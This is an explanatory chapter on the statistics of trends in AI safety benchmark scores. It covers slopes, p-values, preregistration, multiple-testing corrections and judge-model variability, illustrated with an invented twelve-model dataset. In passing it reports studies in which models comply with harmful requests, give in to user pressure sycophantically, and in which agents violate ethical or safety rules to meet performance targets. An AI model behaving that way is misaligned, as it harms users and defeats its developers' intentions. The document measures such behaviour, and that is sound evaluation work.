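# Statistical Inference for Trends in Safety Benchmark Scores Across Model Families

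## Safety scores, model families and what a trend is

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test their models for dangerous behaviour. Much of this testing uses safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, meant to measure some safety-relevant behaviour such as refusing to help with a crime. Because the items stay the same, a researcher can run one benchmark on a series of models, plot the scores against release date or size, and fit a line. A rising line does not by itself show that AI is getting safer.

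Statistical inference is used to judge how much of an apparent trend in scores could be due to chance. Benchmark papers often omit this step. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results. For the rest, readers can't tell whether differences in scores are real or due to chance.

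### From responses to a score

To get a score, a researcher sends the model every item on the benchmark, records the responses and has a judge label each one. The judge is usually another language model following written instructions. *RAS* (2026) uses one of the simplest scoring methods. The judge gives a response 1 if it directly helps with a harmful request and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the average of those labels, which researchers call the attack success rate. A lower rate is safer, so anyone comparing papers has to check whether higher or lower is safer for each score.

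Other scoring rules keep more detail. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out multi-step computer tasks independently. In each of its 40 scenarios, a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. A panel of judge models rated the severity of each run from 0 to 5, and a run counted as misaligned if the median rating was 3 or higher.

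The choice of cut-off matters more in some studies than in others. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions to models controlling a simulated hospital robot. Their main score, the violation rate, was the share of responses in which the judge found a breach of at least one principle of medical ethics. Across models, it correlated almost perfectly with the share of responses that the judge rated 3 or worse on a five-point harmfulness scale. The cut-off made a large difference in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of four generations of Google's Gemma models. Counting every non-refusal as a successful attack in that study overstated the rate of harmful responses two- to threefold in one test and six- to sixteenfold in another, presumably because a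 model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful.

Whatever the rule, the score comes from a limited set of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible questions. The average over the items then estimates how the model would do on the whole pool, and a different draw would give a slightly different number.

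### Families and predictors

A model family is a group of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as successive generations or several sizes of one release. Researchers define the term more or less broadly. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024), which concerns formulas for predicting a model's performance from its scale, treats a family as models that differ only in their number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and amount of training text. *Predictable Scale* (2025) also allows a broad sense, in which the models share training methods, data processing or basic architecture. Studies of safety trends usually group models by product name, such as Claude or Qwen, which is looser still because the developer may have changed nearly everything between one model and the next.

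How analysts define a model family can change the trend they find. Li and colleagues treat Alibaba's small and large Qwen models as separate families. From the older model to its successor, the share of misaligned runs rose by 4.5 percentage points in the small family and fell by 6.7 in the large one. Neither change is clearly distinguishable from sampling noise, but an analyst who averaged the two as one Qwen family would report a fall of about one point and miss the possibility that the small and large models had trends in opposite directions.

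The predictor is the quantity on the horizontal axis. Nakao and Takemoto used two, release date and model size. Across their 72 models, violation rate had a rank correlation of −0.61 with release date, on a scale where 0 means no association and −1 means that every newer model has a lower violation rate than every older one. Its correlation with size was −0.36 among the 46 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Capability can also be the predictor. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as also more aligned (closer to what their developers intend) and sets the goal of raising the slope of this "alignment line". Its graphs illustrate the author's intuitions and contain no data.

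Other possible predictors are generation number, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) and the amount of an intervention meant to make a model safer, such as the number of safety examples in the training data. Newer models are often also bigger, more capable and more expensive to train, so the same scores can rise with several of these quantities at once. Plotting scores against one of them doesn't establish which, if any, causes the rise.

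### The twelve-model example

The worked calculations use one dataset, the twelve-model example, in which both the models and their scores are invented. It has three families, A, B and C, with four generations each, numbered 0 to 3. Every model receives the same 400 harmful requests, and its score is the percentage it handles safely.

| Family | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Slope (points per generation) |
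|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 70 | 69 | 78 | 5 |
| B | 80 | 77 | 84 | 81 | 1 |
| C | 49 | 56 | 53 | 60 | 3 |

The slope is the change in score for one unit of the predictor, estimated by fitting a line. The usual choice is the least-squares line, which makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible. Its slope *b* is

$$b = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

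where each $x_i$ is a generation number, each $y_i$ is the matching score, and the bars mark averages.

For family A, the average generation is 1.5 and the average score is 69.5. The generations differ from their average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the scores differ from their average by −8.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 8.5. Multiplying these differences pair by pair and adding the products gives the numerator, 12.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 12.75 = 25. Squaring the generation differences and adding them gives the denominator, 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5. The slope is 25 / 5 = 5 points per generation.

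A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, so family A's line is at 69.5 − 1.5 × 5 = 62 for generation 0, then at 67, 72 and 77 for the next three. The actual scores differ from it by −1, +3, −3 and +1. All three families have positive slopes, but none improves at every step. Real families can improve less steadily than this. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. The study had only three independent runs per model, too few to establish significance, but Gemma 3 was the worst of the three in every run. A straight line through those figures would slope towards safety and would not show the rise in successful attacks at Gemma 3.

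### Chance and size

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a percentage, Miller gives it as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of items. A score of 70% on 400 requests has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the one-point drop between generations 1 and 2 of family A could easily be due to chance. A slope also has a standard error, which depends on how widely the points scatter around the line.

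A null hypothesis is the assumption, tested against the data, that there is no effect. For family A, it would be that the true slope is zero and the rise from 61 to 78 is due to chance.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no trend and the test's assumptions held. Suppose generation were unrelated to score, so that every order of four different scores was equally likely. Of the 24 possible orders, one rises throughout and one falls throughout. A perfectly ordered series therefore has a p-value of 2/24, or about 0.08, if both directions count. Researchers customarily call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less.

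Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind the calculation together, including the assumption that nobody picked the analysis because its p-value was small. A low p-value indicates that the data fit poorly with these assumptions as a whole, but it doesn't show which one is wrong. Nor does a p-value of 0.03 mean there is a 3% chance that the null hypothesis of no trend is true. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misreadings among students, researchers, clinicians and teachers of statistics.

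A confidence interval is a range of values around an estimate that are reasonably compatible with the data. For the score of 70% on 400 requests, the 95% interval runs from 65.5% to 74.5%, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 95% refers to the method. If researchers computed many such intervals, and the assumptions held each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

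An effect size measures how large a change is, not how surely it differs from zero. Family A's slope of 5 points means that each generation handles 20 more requests out of 400 safely, while family B's slope of 1 point means four more. A change can be statistically significant but small. *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' advice about privacy, safety and security, compares older and newer versions within families. Every difference was significant, with p below 0.001, yet all but one of the changes lay between −3% and +2%.

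### Five claims from one rising line

People use a rising line to support at least five different claims. Stated for the twelve-model example, they are:

1. These models' scores rose. The four models of family A scored higher, on the whole, as the generations went by. This concerns the past and one benchmark.
2. This developer's next model will score higher. Family A's line, carried on to generation 4, reaches 82. To believe that, one needs some reason to think that whatever moved the earlier scores will continue.
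3. Families in general improve. Families A, B and C now stand in for developers that nobody tested, and three families are a small sample however many models each one contains.
4. An intervention caused the rise. If family A's developer added a new kind of safety training along the way, one still has to rule out everything else that changed between generations.
5. The models are safer. This needs a link between 400 test requests and what the models do in the world, with users who word things differently and want different things.

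Each claim needs a kind of evidence that the one before it doesn't, but in practice they tend to be made together. *Alignment is not solved*, a post by a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, draws on scores from automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a judge model rates the result. The post reports that the Claude models of late 2025 scored better than those of May 2025, and that OpenAI's and Google's models had improved too. It credits simple changes to training for much of the progress at Anthropic and concludes that alignment increasingly looks solvable. All of this may be right, and the researcher knows what went into the training, which outsiders don't. But the scores directly support only the first of these statements, for the models on the graph, and the rest depends on the researcher's knowledge of the training.

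Published results differ on whether model families generally improve. Li and colleagues compared nine older models with their successors and found that the misalignment rate fell in five pairs and rose in four. *HelpBench* appears to show a similar pattern, with small changes except for one Qwen model that gained 16%. Nakao and Takemoto found a strong but uneven overall trend towards safety, which was steady in the Claude and GPT families and weaker or irregular in Gemini and Qwen. These findings can all be true because the benchmarks measure different behaviours, and a comparison of neighbouring versions covers much less time than a comparison of models released between January 2024 and April 2026.

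Some researchers state explicitly what their evidence cannot show. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, compares Qwen3.8-27B with its predecessor. On 310 combinations of task and software set-up, the predecessor showed a compromise and the newer model did not, while only five combinations changed the other way. *V³AST-Bench* still states that such comparisons do not isolate the causal effect of training. Li and colleagues likewise rule out causal claims about training interventions, estimates of how often incidents would happen in real use, and any general certificate of safety.

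A better score may not mean a safer model, even when the score is perfect. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both reached the maximum of 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live*, but only because moderation filters on the companies' servers blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. The result is good news about the services, but it doesn't show how either model would have answered.

An analyst also cannot support a chain of inferences just by finding one study for each step. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that good evidence for each of two inferences is not thereby good evidence for the chain that joins them, because the studies may use the same name for different systems, conditions or outcomes. For example, one paper might show that family A's scores rose, and another that a training method reduced harmful answers in another developer's model. Together they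 would not show that the method caused the rise in family A, even if A's developer had used it.

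## Deciding beforehand what is claimed and which tests count

An analyst who has already seen the scores can often find a reasonable-looking analysis that makes a trend significant. The usual protection is to write the analysis down first. This is called preregistration when researchers deposit a dated plan where they can't quietly change it, such as a public registry. Medical researchers have long had to register clinical trials. Psychologists took up the practice after a large 2015 project repeated published studies and found significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. Vaccaro (2026) recounts this history in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* and argues that experiments on language models need preregistration too.

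The plan for analyzing a trend in safety scores has to specify the claim, the predictor, the models, the benchmark, the form of the trend line and the significance level.

### The claim and the predictor

The analyst first picks one of the five claims, because the other decisions depend on it. A claim about families in general requires enough families and a rule for choosing them. A claim that an intervention caused the rise requires models that differ in the intervention and in little else, which a series of ordinary releases seldom provides. If the plan doesn't specify the claim, the analyst may be tempted to present a significant slope as evidence for the most interesting one.

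Release date fits the question most readers have, which is whether newer models do better. But many things change over time, including training methods, data, size and company policy, so a slope against date can't be attributed to any one of them. Generation number has the same weakness, and it also counts a minor update and a complete retraining as equal steps. A model's name can also be unreliable, because a provider can change a hosted model without renaming it. Vaccaro recommends recording the exact version and the date of access.

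Model size is most informative within a single release, where a developer has trained several sizes by much the same method. Across releases, size is confounded with release date. Size is also unavailable for many commercial models.

Training compute reflects both model size and the amount of training text, so it measures the scale of training better than size alone. It doesn't measure capability, because better methods get more out of the same compute, and it doesn't show how much of the effort went into safety. Outsiders often have to estimate compute, and random error in a predictor tends to flatten the fitted slope.

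Capability is the right predictor for testing whether more capable models are safer. Researchers usually measure it with an index that combines many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. Capability can't substitute for time or scale as a predictor. If the safety test itself rewards capability, that may also explain part of the association between capability and the safety score.

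Naming one predictor doesn't separate its effect from those of predictors correlated with it. Parikh (2026), in *Conduct Under Pressure*, sent scripted conversations to 60 models from 13 developers. In each conversation a user pressed the model over four turns, for instance by insisting that 5 × 9 is 54 or pleading for a false doctor's note, and judge models labelled whether the model gave in. Newer models gave in less. Giving in had a rank correlation of −0.67 with release date and −0.64 with capability, but date and capability were correlated at 0.92. The correlation with capability shrank to −0.23 when date was held fixed, and the correlation with date shrank to −0.10 when capability was held fixed. Neither of these adjusted correlations was significant, so Parikh could say that newer generations did better but not whether greater capability was the reason.

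### The models, the benchmark and the line

An analyst can include every release, only each developer's flagships, or also fine-tuned derivatives, which are versions that someone has trained further for a special purpose. The full set of releases shows what a developer offered. Flagships show its best effort at each date but leave out the small, cheap models that many people use. Derivatives share most of their parent's training, so they add data points without adding as much independent evidence. Derivatives made to remove refusals also lower the scores for reasons that have little to do with the original developer.

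Family B in the twelve-model example shows how much the inclusion rule can matter. Its scores are 80, 77, 84 and 81, which give a slope of 1 point per generation. Leaving out generation 0, perhaps because it was only a preview, doubles the slope to 2. Leaving out generation 1 instead, perhaps because the developer soon withdrew it, lowers the slope to about 0.6. Both reasons sound sensible, so an analyst who had already seen the scores could choose whichever gave the slope they wanted.

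The plan also needs a rule for models that become unavailable. When Parikh ran a second set of conversations, six of the 60 models could no longer run. Parikh added four others and recorded each change and the reason for it. One amendment came after the scoring, but it removed a model that was not used in the comparisons between developers.

The primary benchmark is the one whose result decides the claim. Other benchmarks can support or qualify that result but can't replace it. Choosing the primary benchmark beforehand includes specifying the judge model, its instructions, the cut-off and the treatment of unusual responses. For example, the two perfect scores on *AIR-BENCH Live* came from counting filtered prompts as refusals. If those prompts had been left out, neither model would have had a score.

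The simplest choice is to fit a straight line against generation. With size or compute, analysts usually take the logarithm first, because models differ by factors of ten or more. A rank correlation fits no line and uses only the order of the models, but technical details such as how ties are handled can still change the result. In Parikh's first set, the share of conversations in which a model gave in took only six distinct values across 60 models, so many models tied. Giving tied models their average rank produces the correlation of −0.64 with capability, while ranking them by their order in the file produces anything from −0.55 to −0.63.

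The test also has to be able to reach the chosen significance level. A two-sided rank test on four generations of one family can't give a p-value below about 0.08, so it can't find a significant trend at the 0.05 level. If only one direction will count as evidence, that belongs in the plan too.

### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a p-value can mislead even when the analyst ran only one test, if different data would have led to a different test. This can happen without the analyst running dozens of tests and knowingly reporting the best one, which few do.

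Suppose an analyst plots all releases, sees no clear trend, notices that the small models are erratic and fits a line to the flagships only. If the full set had shown a significant trend, the analyst would have reported it and stopped. Suppose also that there is no real trend and that each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive. The analyst's chance of reporting a false trend is then between 5% and 10%, depending on how closely the two analyses agree.

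A p-value depends on how the analyst would have handled the other datasets that chance could have produced. Gelman and Loken argue that analysts who use p-values are therefore open to criticism for what they would have done with data they never saw, even if that seems unfair.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a psychology paper by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women were three times more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken accept this but still find many choices that could have been made differently. Beall and Tracy combined red and pink, but a result for either colour alone would have suited their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the cycle as fertile, while a similar paper in the same journal used days 7 to 14 and left several other days out of the comparison. They also kept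 9 of the 24 women in one sample who didn't meet the stated rule for inclusion.

Vaccaro lists about thirty such choices in experiments on language models, including the model family, the version, whether to use a base or fine-tuned model, how to handle refusals and which statistical test to run. As a demonstration, Vaccaro measured anchoring, the tendency of a number seen beforehand to pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and rule for outliers. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. Some of this spread probably reflects real differences between models and questions rather than error. But a researcher could have picked three models from three families that all showed human-like anchoring, and readers would have mistaken the agreement for a robustness check.

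### Correcting for many tests

The problem is easier to calculate when the analyst runs all the tests openly. Eight benchmarks in three model families give 24 slopes and so 24 tests. If no family has a real trend on any benchmark, each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the expected number is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71$$

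or 71%. In practice the tests are unlikely to be independent, because the same models take all eight benchmarks. The expected number stays at 1.2, but false positives may then arrive in clusters, with none in most studies and several in a few. A cluster is easy to misread as several benchmarks confirming one another.

Corrections lower the threshold that each p-value must meet. Take four tests with p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.30. Without a correction, three of them are significant at 0.05. The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests and keeps only results at or below 0.0125. This holds the familywise error rate, the probability of even one false positive in the whole set, to 5%. ("Family" here means a set of tests, not a model family.)

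*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives the same guarantee with easier thresholds. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here 0.004 passes at 0.0125 but 0.02 fails at 0.0167, so Holm's procedure keeps one result, as Bonferroni would. If the second p-value had been 0.015, only Holm's procedure would have kept it.

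The guarantee has a short proof. Suppose *k* of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first reaches one of them, at least *k* hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/*k*. The chance that any of the *k* has a p-value at or below 0.05/*k* is at most *k* × 0.05/*k* = 0.05, however the tests are related. Holm concluded that researchers should use the procedure wherever they would use Bonferroni.

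In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995), Benjamini and Hochberg instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false positives among the results that the analyst keeps. Their procedure starts from the largest of *m* p-values and compares the *i*-th smallest with a threshold of 0.05 × *i*/*m*. The analyst keeps the first result that passes and all those with smaller p-values. In the example, 0.30 is above its threshold of 0.05, but 0.03 is below its threshold of 0.0375, so the analyst keeps three results.

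That procedure doesn't work for every set of tests. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) proves that it works when the tests are independent or positively dependent, which roughly means that a high result on one makes high results on the others more likely. For all other cases, the paper gives a stricter version that first divides 0.05 by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. With four tests that sum is 2.083, so 0.05 becomes 0.024. Now 0.30, 0.03 and 0.02 fail, and only 0.004 passes.

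| P-value | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.006 |
| 0.02 | 0.0167 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.018 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| Results kept | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Holm's procedure suits a small number of tests that each support a separate claim. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a longer list in which a few false positives would do little harm. Benjamini and Yekutieli illustrate the difference with a trial of a drug for cancer that had spread to the bones. The trial compared 18 outcomes, and the six with p-values below 0.05 were all reported as significant. A familywise correction keeps two of them, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps four.

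Safety benchmarks can easily violate positive dependence. A model that refuses more often tends to score higher on a benchmark of harmful requests and lower on an over-refusal benchmark, which penalises refusing harmless requests. If an analyst tests both for improvement, a lucky result on one makes an unlucky result on the other more likely.

Parikh had a similar worry. The study recorded whether a model gave in and used 17 codes to describe how it gave in or held firm, such as warning the user or naming the user's feelings. It then tested whether each code varied by developer. Because 65 of the 136 pairs of codes correlated negatively, Parikh chose the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, under which six codes varied significantly. Benjamini-Hochberg would have added a seventh, probing the user with questions, because its p-value of 0.007 is below that method's threshold of about 0.021 but above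 the Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold of about 0.006.

However, the negative correlations don't show that Benjamini-Hochberg was invalid here, because its condition applies to the test statistics. Parikh's statistic measured how much of the variation between models lay between developers, whatever its direction, so two codes that were exact mirror images of each other would get the same value. Benjamini-Hochberg might therefore have been valid, but nobody has shown that it was, and the safer choice reduced the number of significant codes by only one. Parikh also reported the results for all 17 codes, so readers can apply a different correction themselves.

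### The case against correcting exploratory work

Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect. With 24 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/24, or about 0.002, to pass Holm's procedure, and a model family with four generations will rarely produce a p-value that small. Benjamini and Yekutieli observe that this loss has led many practitioners to ignore the problem of multiple tests. Someone who scans 24 safety trends for signs of decline may reasonably prefer several false alarms to one missed warning. The choice of which tests to count is also partly arbitrary, since there is no rule for whether to include benchmarks the same team ran last year.

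Gelman and Loken say that preregistration hardly seems possible for most of their own projects, because they have learned too much from looking at data and could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance. They add that preregistration means little for public data that researchers already know well, and anyone analysing a published leaderboard is in the same position. Gelman (2014), in *In one of life's horrible ironies*, noted the awkwardness of having co-written a paper on why researchers usually don't have to worry about multiple comparisons. As an alternative, Gelman favours estimating all the effects together in one multilevel model, though he and Loken concede that this has practical difficulties too.

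Analysts can explore without correction if they don't present the p-values as proof. They report every comparison, label the work exploratory and test what they found on new data. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also calls for reporting prompts that researchers tried and abandoned, and for defining in advance which set of tests will be corrected together. A new test can overturn a result that looked secure. Gelman and Loken describe a team that found a large and significant effect, then repeated the study with a fixed protocol and an estimated 99% chance of detecting the effect again, and got a p-value of 0.59.

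It is harder to guarantee that the data are new with language models, because anyone can run a released model and write the "plan" afterwards. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that cheap reruns make it easy to search through prompts and models without disclosing it, and asks researchers to state how many they tried beforehand, though dishonest researchers can still lie about this. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter solution, registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. This would be a good test of trends across generations, but a slow one, since each new generation adds only one point per family.

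Parikh used a quicker method, writing six new scenarios after seeing the first results. Under the registered rule, the finding about developers would count as replicated if at least four of the six surviving codes varied by developer again and at least three of the four predicted developer profiles held. The results met both minimums exactly. They are evidence that the pattern carries over to new conversations, but they provide little evidence about future models because the models tested were nearly the same as before.

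A registered rule is useful only if researchers report when they fail to meet it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, tested whether models reject physically impossible engineering designs. To check their method of classifying replies, they required at least 85% agreement with an independent coder. In one class the coder agreed on 32 of 38 replies, or 84%, so they reported the check as only partly successful. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) set a stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation from the plan makes every claim "descriptive only". After one such deviation, the paper gave no verdict on its fourth study. Such a strict rule may penalise harmless changes, but it stops researchers from deciding afterwards which deviations to excuse.

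### A short analysis plan

A plan for the twelve-model example, extended by seven secondary benchmarks, could be as short as this:

| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | Scores rose within families A, B and C from generation 0 to generation 3. The authors make no claim about causes or other families. |
| Predictor | Generation number. |
| Models | Every general-purpose release in the three families up to a stated date, with exact versions and no fine-tuned derivatives. The authors list unavailable models and don't replace them. |
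| Primary benchmark | The 400 harmful requests, with the judge model, its instructions and the cut-off attached. Prompts that a filter blocks count as handled safely, and the authors report their number. |
| Line | A least-squares straight line through each family's scores, in percentage points per generation. |
| Main tests | One slope per family, with the direction of the test stated, at 0.05 after Holm's correction across the three. |
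| Secondary tests | The 21 slopes on the other seven benchmarks, with the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction at 0.05. The authors report all of them and label any further analysis exploratory. |
| Prior knowledge | Scores the authors have already seen, and the prompts and models they tried in pilot runs. |
| Changes | The date and reason for each. Any claim that a change affects becomes descriptive. |

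## Making scores comparable and measuring their noise

Even with a careful plan, a trend line can be misleading because something other than the models changed between tests, or because every score contains chance error. Analysts can prevent most of the unwanted changes by testing all the models in the same way, and they can measure the chance error that they can't remove.

### What has to stay the same

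Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, treat the whole test set-up as one measuring instrument. Theirs consists of the scenarios, the scoring rubric, an auditor model that plays the user, a judge model, the sampling settings and the number of reruns. If any of these changes, they consider it a new instrument, whose scores aren't directly comparable with the old one's.

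A safety score depends most obviously on the benchmark's items. Suppose a model handles 280 of 400 requests safely, and someone then removes 50 hard requests, of which the model had handled only 10 safely. Its score rises from 70% to 77%, though the model hasn't changed.

Prompts matter just as much, including the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight versions of Google's Gemini for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is worse. The average score was 2.21 without a system prompt and 1.16 with a short instruction to correct false premises. That difference of 1.05 exceeds the largest change between neighbouring generations tested without the instruction, which was 0.74. An analyst who tested old models without the instruction and new ones with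 it could therefore report a large improvement caused entirely by the prompt.

Sampling settings include the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Many recent models can also reason at length before answering or use tools such as web search, which older models often can't do. The analyst has to choose between settings that all the models share and each model's defaults. Shared settings may test a new model in a mode that few people use, while defaults make it hard to separate changes in the model from changes in the product. Either choice is defensible if the analyst states it and applies it consistently.

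Test conditions can differ between models even when the settings are the same. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, gave three OpenAI models the same scripted messages, system prompt, temperature and length limit, with no tools. But one of them, o4-mini, is a reasoning model and GPT-4o isn't, so the models didn't all produce their answers in the same way.

### How much the judge matters

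Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Zhang then wrote 12 versions of the instructions for the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge had to either assess the answer claim by claim or give one overall verdict, with or without the persona of a safety expert. Each of these four combinations came in three wordings.

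| Model tested | Lowest harmful-response rate (%) | Highest (%) | Largest gap from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

The answers were the same throughout, so DeepSeek V3's rate nearly tripled because of the judge's instructions. Most of the variation came from wording, not from the choice of method or persona. Zhang points out that the strictest wording called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", but this can't fully explain the strictness, because the third wording was also the strictest for most models when the judge had no persona.

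The harmful-response rate for copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the benchmark, varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. Scores might vary much less on a benchmark without copyright requests. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which prompt wording gives the right answer.

A judge that is too strict or too lenient need not distort a trend, provided it is equally so for every model. Changing judges midway is more damaging. Suppose a new judge adds *d* points to the scores of the last two generations (2 and 3) in a four-generation family. Those generations lie 0.5 and 1.5 above the average generation, so the numerator of the slope formula grows by 2*d* and, with a denominator of 5, the slope rises by 0.4*d*. For family B in the twelve-model example, a new judge that is five points more generous would raise the slope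 from 1 point per generation to 3. A shift of 24 points, the size of the gap for DeepSeek V3, would add almost 10 points per generation.

### New versions of a judge

A judge can change without the analyst choosing a new one, because companies update and withdraw the models they host. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a small set of proposals and 0.73 on a larger one. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made it almost useless as a judge.

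In essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that an upgrade within one judge family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. These shifts weren't measured on safety tests, so their sizes may not carry over, but they show that newer judges aren't always stricter.

Adding a constant to the old scores does not always make them comparable with the new ones. Gemma 4 graded weak proposals more strictly than Gemma 3 did, and strong ones more leniently. Two proposals with the same old score could get different new scores, so no formula could recover the new scores from the old ones alone.

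The better remedy is to store every response and, when the judge changes, rescore the whole series with the same judge version and instructions. This removes any trend caused by switching judges. Rescoring costs money but doesn't require access to the old models, some of which may no longer be available.

Rescoring doesn't remove the judge's own biases. If a judge scores weak responses too low and strong ones too high, an improving family will have a steeper slope under that judge than under a less biased one. Rescoring the series with a second judge from another developer is a sensible way to check whether the slope stays about the same.

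Asking the same judge several times is a much weaker check, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that taking the majority of five votes from a small Qwen judge raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Keough had four judges score 1,200 of the Gemini responses several times each. Roughly half of the noise came from differences between judges, which more votes from one judge cannot reduce.

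If nobody stored the old responses, an anchor set can at least detect a change of judge. An anchor set is a fixed set of human-labeled responses that the current judge rescores at intervals. Because these responses never change, a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels means the judge has changed (Li 2026, *Who Drifted*). When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs. Smaller checks can miss shifts, and in *LLM Judges as Raters* a set of 20 essays caught four out of five.

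The Gemini audit shows why analysts should also record which judge gave each score. Keough meant to use one main judge, but the code would have switched to another model if the quota ran out, and a script that produced part of the data specified a third. Nobody logged which model judged which response, so the released data can't show whether the judge ever changed. Keough looked for sudden jumps in how often the judge's repeated votes agreed and found none, but calls this weak evidence that the judge stayed the same.

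Mixing batches of data created a false trend in the same audit. Keough compared the main judge with DeepSeek V3, and the amount by which the main judge was stricter seemed to fall from 0.56 points for Gemini 2.0 to 0.19 for Gemini 3.0. The 0.19 figure combined two batches collected separately. Within the one batch that covered all three generations, the difference stayed roughly constant, at 0.56, 0.50 and 0.51.

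### The noise in one score

Current practice in measuring noise owes much to Miller, who applied methods long used in other sciences to language model tests. The basic formula, the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, follows from treating each of the *n* items as a draw that scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The average score is *p*. An item that scores 1 is 1 − *p* away from that average, and an item that scores 0 is *p* away. The variance, which is the average squared distance, is therefore

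$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Averaging *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result, which is 2.3 points for a score of 70% on 400 items. Halving that error takes four times as many items. If a scoring rule gives partial credit, *p*(1 − *p*) is usually too large, so analysts should use the observed variance of the item scores instead.

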